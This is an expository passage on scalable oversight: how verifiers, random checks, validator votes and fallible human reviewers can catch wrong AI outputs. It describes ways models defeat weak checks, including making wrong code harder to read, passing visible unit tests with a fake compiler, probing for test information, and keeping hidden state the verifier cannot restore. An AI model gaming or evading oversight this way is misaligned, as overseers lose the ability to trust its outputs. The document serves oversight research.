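The code in the second step stops a model from changing its record after learning what the verifier wants to see. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) does this without cryptography. The verifier saves a copy of the model's state just after the model has fixed its record, asks about one entry, then restores the saved state before asking about another. The model has no memory of the other questions, so it cannot adapt its answer to suit them.

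*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a similar idea called cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate.

For ε-robust computations, Guan and colleagues prove that an honest model always passes and that a cheating model, even one with unlimited computing power, passes at most a third of the time. Repeating the test can make the chance of successful cheating as small as the verifier wants. The number of human judgements is proportional to 1/ε. After the verifier has read the computation's instructions once, its remaining work depends mainly on ε and the lengths of the question and answer. The honest model's work grows in proportion to the length of the computation.

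The guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere that the verifier does not restore. For example, a model that could write to an outside file or send a message might keep a record of earlier questions. A developer would therefore have to isolate the model during the test.

Guan and colleagues also ran the protocol with an image classifier in place of human judgement. In each computation, the classifier saw many views of a handwritten digit, each showing six pixels, and a majority vote of its answers decided whether the image was a particular digit. The number of views ranged from 256 to about 67 million, but the verifier typically needed only 74 to 80 of the classifier's answers. At the largest size, the verifier took about an eighth as long as a direct run of the computation, while the prover took about 60 times as long as a direct run. The chance of accepting a false result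 was less than one in a trillion.

This shows that the software works and that the number of checks stays almost constant as the computation grows. The experiment involved no language models and no provers that tried to cheat. The researchers also chose 50 images for which the vote was robust. They point out that the verifier could have estimated such a simple majority without a prover by sampling about as many views itself. The protocol becomes necessary when later questions depend on earlier answers, a case they did not test.

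Both 2026 proposals assume that the verifier has a full description of the computation and lacks only the time to carry it out. For the company's records, someone would first have to specify every sub-question and how the answers combine. Chen and colleagues list the harder case, checking a model on a task that nobody knows how to do, as an open problem.

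## When weak checks hold against a model trained to pass them

In the protocols of Chen and colleagues and of Guan and colleagues, the model must commit to its record before the verifier picks the entries to check. The same rule is one of five conditions that decide whether simpler weak checks keep working under optimisation pressure. The others concern coverage, shared mistakes, the number of attempts and how the checks are combined.

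### Choosing checks after the output is fixed

Suppose a program is wrong on a fraction f of its possible inputs, and the validator tests it on random inputs after the model has finished writing it. When an input exposes the fault, the validator notices with probability d. Each check then catches the fault with probability fd, and n independent checks all miss it with probability

(1 − fd)ⁿ

If f is 0.05 and d is 0.7, 60 checks all miss the fault about 12% of the time. Getting that down to 1% takes 130 checks.

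The formula doesn't apply if the model has the inputs in advance, because it can write a program that is right on those 60 inputs and wrong elsewhere. Predictable inputs cause a milder version of the same problem, as the evaluators' simple tests did in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

Training can lower f even when the inputs are kept secret. Wrong programs earn more reward when their faults rarely show, so the faults that remain after training tend to be rare. If f falls to 0.001, the same 60 checks miss the fault 96% of the time. This may not matter if all inputs are equally important, since the program is right 99.9% of the time, but it matters a great deal if the program fails only on very large payments. Training can also lower d, for example by making the output harder to read.

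### Tests that expose any wrong answer

For a few tasks, f has a mathematically proven minimum that training cannot lower. The standard example is a test for matrix multiplication that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. Suppose a model claims that matrix C is the product of matrices A and B. The validator picks a random column t of 0s and 1s and compares A(Bt) with Ct, which avoids multiplying A by B.

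Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). Their product has the rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but the model's answer, C, has the rows (4, 6) and (10, 13). If t is (1, 1), then A(Bt) is (10, 22) and Ct is (10, 23), so the test exposes the error. The test also exposes it if t is (0, 1), but not if t is (0, 0) or (1, 0).

Any wrong product C fails the test for at least half of the possible columns t. A wrong entry in C is multiplied by one number in t, and switching that number between 0 and 1 changes the gap between A(Bt) and Ct by the size of the error, so the gap can't be zero both times. The probability that ten random columns all miss the error is therefore at most 1/1,024. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications, while ten tests take about 30 million.

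The guarantee depends on the model being unable to predict t. If it could predict that t would be (1, 1), it could answer with the rows (4, 6) and (11, 11). The two errors in the second row would cancel, and the wrong answer would pass every time.

*Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) applied a similar idea to programs. A checker tests a program's answer to one input by running the same program on related inputs. According to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, this gives a probabilistic guarantee for that input only, whereas formal verification covers every input before the program runs.

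For example, suppose a program claims that two network diagrams differ in more than the labels on their points. The checker secretly picks one of the diagrams at random, shuffles its labels, and asks the program whether the result matches the first diagram. If the diagrams do differ, a correct program answers yes when the checker picked the first one and no otherwise. If they are the same apart from their labels, the program cannot tell which one the checker picked, so it gives the expected answer only half the time. A false claim therefore passes 20 rounds only about once in a million attempts, even if the program was trained on this exact procedure.

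Both tests rely on an exact mathematical relation between the right answer and the checks. Nobody has found such a relation for a biography or a legal memo. For that kind of work f is only an estimate, and training can make it wrong.

### Checking how the parts fit

More checks don't help with faults that no check can expose. Suppose 20% of wrong outputs have only such faults, and a check catches each of the others with probability 0.035, as in the example above. Then about 29% of wrong outputs pass 60 checks, and 20% still pass 600. Training would tend to raise that share, because those outputs always pass.

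Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give an example with complete coverage. A model proposes a schedule for a conference with ten sessions and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists 100 requirements. Ten require a session to fit the availability of its speakers and room, and the other 90 each require that two particular sessions not clash over a speaker or a room. Any conflict breaks at least one requirement, so a schedule that meets all 100 has no conflicts.

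An organiser who looked at each session separately would check only ten of these requirements. If the same speaker had a talk from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, both sessions could pass. The fuel program that mixed miles and kilometres had the same kind of fault. The number of requirements about pairs also grows quickly, reaching 2,450 of the 2,500 requirements with 50 sessions.

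The organiser has to write the list without the model's help, or the model could leave out the requirement that its schedule breaks. Checking the whole list is also better than sampling from it when a schedule breaks only one requirement. A hundred random draws, with replacement, from 100 requirements would miss the broken one 37% of the time. Sampling saves work when one fault shows up in many of the possible checks, as a wrong matrix entry does in Freivalds' test.

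### Validators that make the same mistakes

The students who used APEL picked the right output 72% of the time. The table shows how often a majority of validators this accurate would be right on yes-or-no questions, depending on how their mistakes are related.

| Mistakes | Majority of 5 right | Majority of 101 right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 86% | over 99.9% |
| Half fall on questions that everyone gets wrong | 83% | 86% |
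| All shared | 72% | 72% |

With only five validators, sharing half of their mistakes does little harm, but it sets a ceiling of 86% that adding more validators can't raise. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the similar point that asking one model repeatedly reduces random variation but leaves a shared systematic error unchanged.

Models share many of their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 exam questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. Some of this overlap may come from options that would tempt anyone, but shared mistakes make a majority vote less reliable whatever their cause.

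*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy would predict. Its measure, κₚ, works like Cohen's kappa, except that it replaces chance agreement with the agreement expected from two models with the same accuracies but unrelated mistakes. For example, two such models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions should agree on about 65% of them (0.8² + 0.2²/3). If the measured models agree on 90%, κₚ is about 0.71. The full measure uses the probability each model gives each option, not just its final choice.

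The researchers then had nine models judge written answers from 39 models, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explained part of this, but the correlations still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers controlled for it. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

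In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. Both studies used models that are now old and measured similarity mostly on multiple-choice questions, and Goel and colleagues note that they have not shown that similarity causes judges to be lenient. But if the trend has continued, a vote among the best models is a weaker check than their individual accuracy suggests.

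More recent results show that voting can be less accurate than using the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the vote often failed to pick that answer. In a small exploratory test, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that four models from two companies all answered six of 46 science questions incorrectly.

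The overlap varies widely between pairs of models. On a scale where 0 means that two models never give the same wrong answer, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) gives values from 0.021 to 0.465 for four pairs. It therefore makes sense to measure the overlap before combining validators. Choosing models from different companies does not guarantee low overlap. Kim and colleagues found two such models, with no publicly reported connection, that gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

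Even a measured overlap between validators' errors may underestimate the overlap on a trained proposer's output. If developers reward a model for winning a majority of votes, they reward exactly the errors that most validators miss.

### Allowing many attempts

Suppose a wrong output has a 5% chance of passing. If the proposer makes 50 independent attempts and all of them are wrong, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Keeping that risk to 5% would require a check that passes each wrong output only about 0.1% of the time.

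If each check catches the fault with probability 0.035, guarding against 50 attempts takes 194 checks per output, little more than twice the 85 needed for a single attempt. This holds only if the validator draws new inputs for every attempt. If it reuses the old ones, they will miss the same faults every time, and the proposer only has to find one such fault.

The share of accepted outputs that are correct also depends on the proposer's success rate. If only one output in 100 is correct, and the check passes every correct output and 5% of wrong ones, only about 17% of accepted outputs are correct. Someone who sees one accepted program therefore needs to know how many attempts came before it. METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a model may also use some of its attempts to look for information about the tests.

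### Combining verdicts that are sometimes wrong

Suppose an output has 20 parts and the validator checks each one. If it wrongly rejects 5% of correct parts and every part must pass, about 64% of entirely correct outputs fail (1 − 0.95²⁰). The next table compares this rule with two others, assuming that mistakes are independent and that the validator rejects 70% of wrong parts.

| Rule | Correct outputs rejected | Outputs with one wrong part accepted |
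|---|---|---|
| All 20 parts must pass | 64% | 11% |
| At least 18 parts must pass | 8% | 81% |
| Three validators vote on each part, and all parts must pass | 14% | 19% |

Allowing two parts to fail means most correct outputs pass, but so do most outputs with a single serious error. That may be acceptable for an essay with one wrong date, but not for a schedule with a double booking. Having three validators vote on each part keeps both error rates below 20%, but it takes 60 judgments instead of 20, and the advantage shrinks if the validators make the same mistakes.

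APEL can use a more forgiving rule because each of its questions tests the whole query, so later answers can correct for an earlier mistake. When the checks cover different parts, passing the check on one part is no evidence that another part is right.

### Sub-tasks that still need judgment

All of these calculations assume that each check has a right answer and that someone knows roughly how often the validator gets it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that important kinds of work do not meet these assumptions. They consider a plan in which AI agents do the research needed to decide whether the next generation of agents is safe. This research would produce a probability that the new agent is not covertly pursuing its own aims.

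Splitting that assessment into smaller questions doesn't remove the need for judgment. One sub-task might be to decide how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to the new agent. Experts may disagree, and they can't safely wait for the outcome to settle the matter, because a mistake could mean releasing a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues also expect optimisation pressure to concentrate the agents' mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

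Their other objection concerns combining the answers. Suppose ten papers each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and the new agent is unsafe only if all ten are wrong. If the papers are independent, the risk is one in ten billion. If half of each paper's risk comes from an assumption that all ten share, the risk is about 5%. Without knowing how the papers are related, one can say only that the risk is at most 10%. So even if each paper is sound by its own standards, the combined estimate could be wrong by a factor of hundreds of millions.

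According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing oversight methods have no satisfactory way to recombine such answers. Reading only a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but the result would then depend on who chose them. Prover-estimator debate partly addresses the problem, because its definition of a stable argument allows for mistakes that are related in any way. But it works only for conclusions that would hold despite those mistakes.

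Despite this objection, Bowkis and colleagues accept that decomposition helps if people can judge each sub-task more reliably than the whole. They consider it an open question how often this is true of safety research.

### A human checker who makes mistakes

Zhang and colleagues show how much a validator can guarantee when the person doing the checks is fallible. In each round, the person questions the model about a claim and carries out a check. The guarantee needs two limits on error:

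- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly.
- 1 − c is the highest chance that the person carries out the check incorrectly.

In the worst case, every check that the person gets wrong passes. A false claim then passes a round with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

This is the earlier expression 1 − fd, with f replaced by 1 − q and d by c. The procedure starts with a score of 1 and divides it by q̄ each time the claim passes a check. It rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk of false acceptance the person will tolerate.

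For a false claim, the score does not grow on average, because the gain from passing a check at most offsets the expected loss from failing it. If a score starts at 1, never goes below zero and does not grow on average, it reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. This bound holds whatever answers the model gives and however it adapts to the questions.

A true claim can fail because the person makes a mistake or the model does not supply usable evidence. If the model supplies usable evidence in each round with probability at least a, a true claim passes n rounds with probability at least (ac)ⁿ. Longer reviews therefore accept fewer false claims but reject more true ones.

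Suppose the check is Freivalds' test, so q is 0.5. Suppose also that the person carries it out correctly 98% of the time and that the model always supplies usable evidence. The aim is to accept at most 5% of false claims and reject at most 10% of true ones.

| Checks | False claims accepted, at most | True claims rejected, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.8% | 7.8% |
| 5 | 3.5% | 9.6% |
| 6 | 1.8% | 11.4% |

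Only a review of exactly five checks is certain to meet both targets. With weaker checks, there may be no number of checks that is certain to meet both. If a random requirement from the list of 100 exposes a conflict with probability 1/100 and the person is right 90% of the time, the review must require 332 passes in a row to keep the false-acceptance rate within 5%. A correct schedule would almost certainly fail before then.

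Following up on a suspicious answer may be sensible, but follow-up questions don't count toward the procedure's guarantee unless someone can show how often they expose false claims. Zhang and colleagues suggest mixing follow-up questions with random ones, without telling the model which is which. If only a fifth of the questions about the schedule are random, the number of passes needed rises from 332 to 1,663.

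Zhang and colleagues also compared five rounds of Freivalds' test with multiplying the matrices directly once, given the same total effort. Under their assumptions about each task's difficulty, only the five rounds met both targets. Halving the assumed difficulty of direct multiplication removed the advantage. The values of c in these examples are illustrative, since no people took part.

The researchers ran simulations with two language models, but without the fixed checks or the running score. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of another Claude model's wrong first answers without a change, and 67% of its right ones. On a harder set of questions, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones. One possible reason is that the verifier lacked the knowledge needed to generate useful questions.

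The theorems do not require the rounds to be independent, but correlated mistakes can still be a problem because c has to hold in every round, even after earlier mistakes that nobody noticed. Someone who always misreads one column of the records has no useful c for checks that involve that column. The limit must also hold when the model words accurate evidence in a confusing way. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training made wrong programs harder to read, so a value of c measured before training could have been too high afterwards.

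This approach therefore deals with occasional human errors on claims that are definitely true or false. Zhang and colleagues say it does not cover contested judgments, and nobody can calculate q for how relevant an experiment is. The objection from Bowkis and colleagues still applies to the kind of safety assessments they describe.

### How the cases compare

The table sets the methods from the earlier sections against the five conditions, with Freivalds' test as a reference point.

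| Method | Are the checks unpredictable? | What can escape every check | Source of shared mistakes | Combination rule | Training or selection, with one result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freivalds' test | Yes, random | Nothing | Faulty arithmetic | All must pass | Every wrong product fails at least half the time |
| Evaluators' own program tests | Unseen, but predictable | Faults on large or unusual inputs | Evaluators' preference for easy tests | One overall verdict | Training raised false acceptance by 18.3 points |
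| APEL | Yes, chosen after the candidates | Faults that all candidates share | Misreading the request | Bayesian update | Neither; accuracy rose from 59% to 75% |
| Unit tests | Often not | Faults on untested inputs | Test writers' habits | Usually all must pass | Selection kept a fake compiler that passed 97% of visible tests |
| D5 | New texts for the final check | Causes and patterns across texts | One bias applied to every text | Difference between averages | Training raised validity by 0.15 on the model's verdicts, 0.03 on people's |
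| Repairing split programs | Tests fixed but hidden | Faults that the tests miss | Misleading names for parts | All must pass | Neither; non-experts repaired 63%, up from 30% |
| Ruled-out answers | Yes, random | A list without the right answer | Not tested | Average over many questions | Selection found systems that beat hand-designed ones |
| Claim-by-claim checks | No, the model chooses the claims | Omissions and misleading order | One source for all claims | Share supported | Training on trivial claims raised a score from 54% to 83% |
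| Divided rubrics | No, the criteria are fixed | Requirements missing from the rubric | Judges based on one model | Weighted share met | Revised memos won approval for 55% of unmet criteria at least once |
| Debate | Partly, an opponent picks the branch | Obfuscated arguments | Consistent human misjudgment | The final sub-claim decides | Training small models left the estimator about 60% accurate |
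| Sampled human judgments | Yes, random | Results that hinge on very few judgments | Consistent human misjudgment | All samples must match | Neither; a test with no cheating needed about 80 judgments |

Ruled-out answers and sampled human judgments are the methods closest to Freivalds' test in how the checks are chosen, but the experiments on them used answer keys and an image classifier instead of people. APEL used unpredictable checks with real people, but its proposer never learned from their answers.
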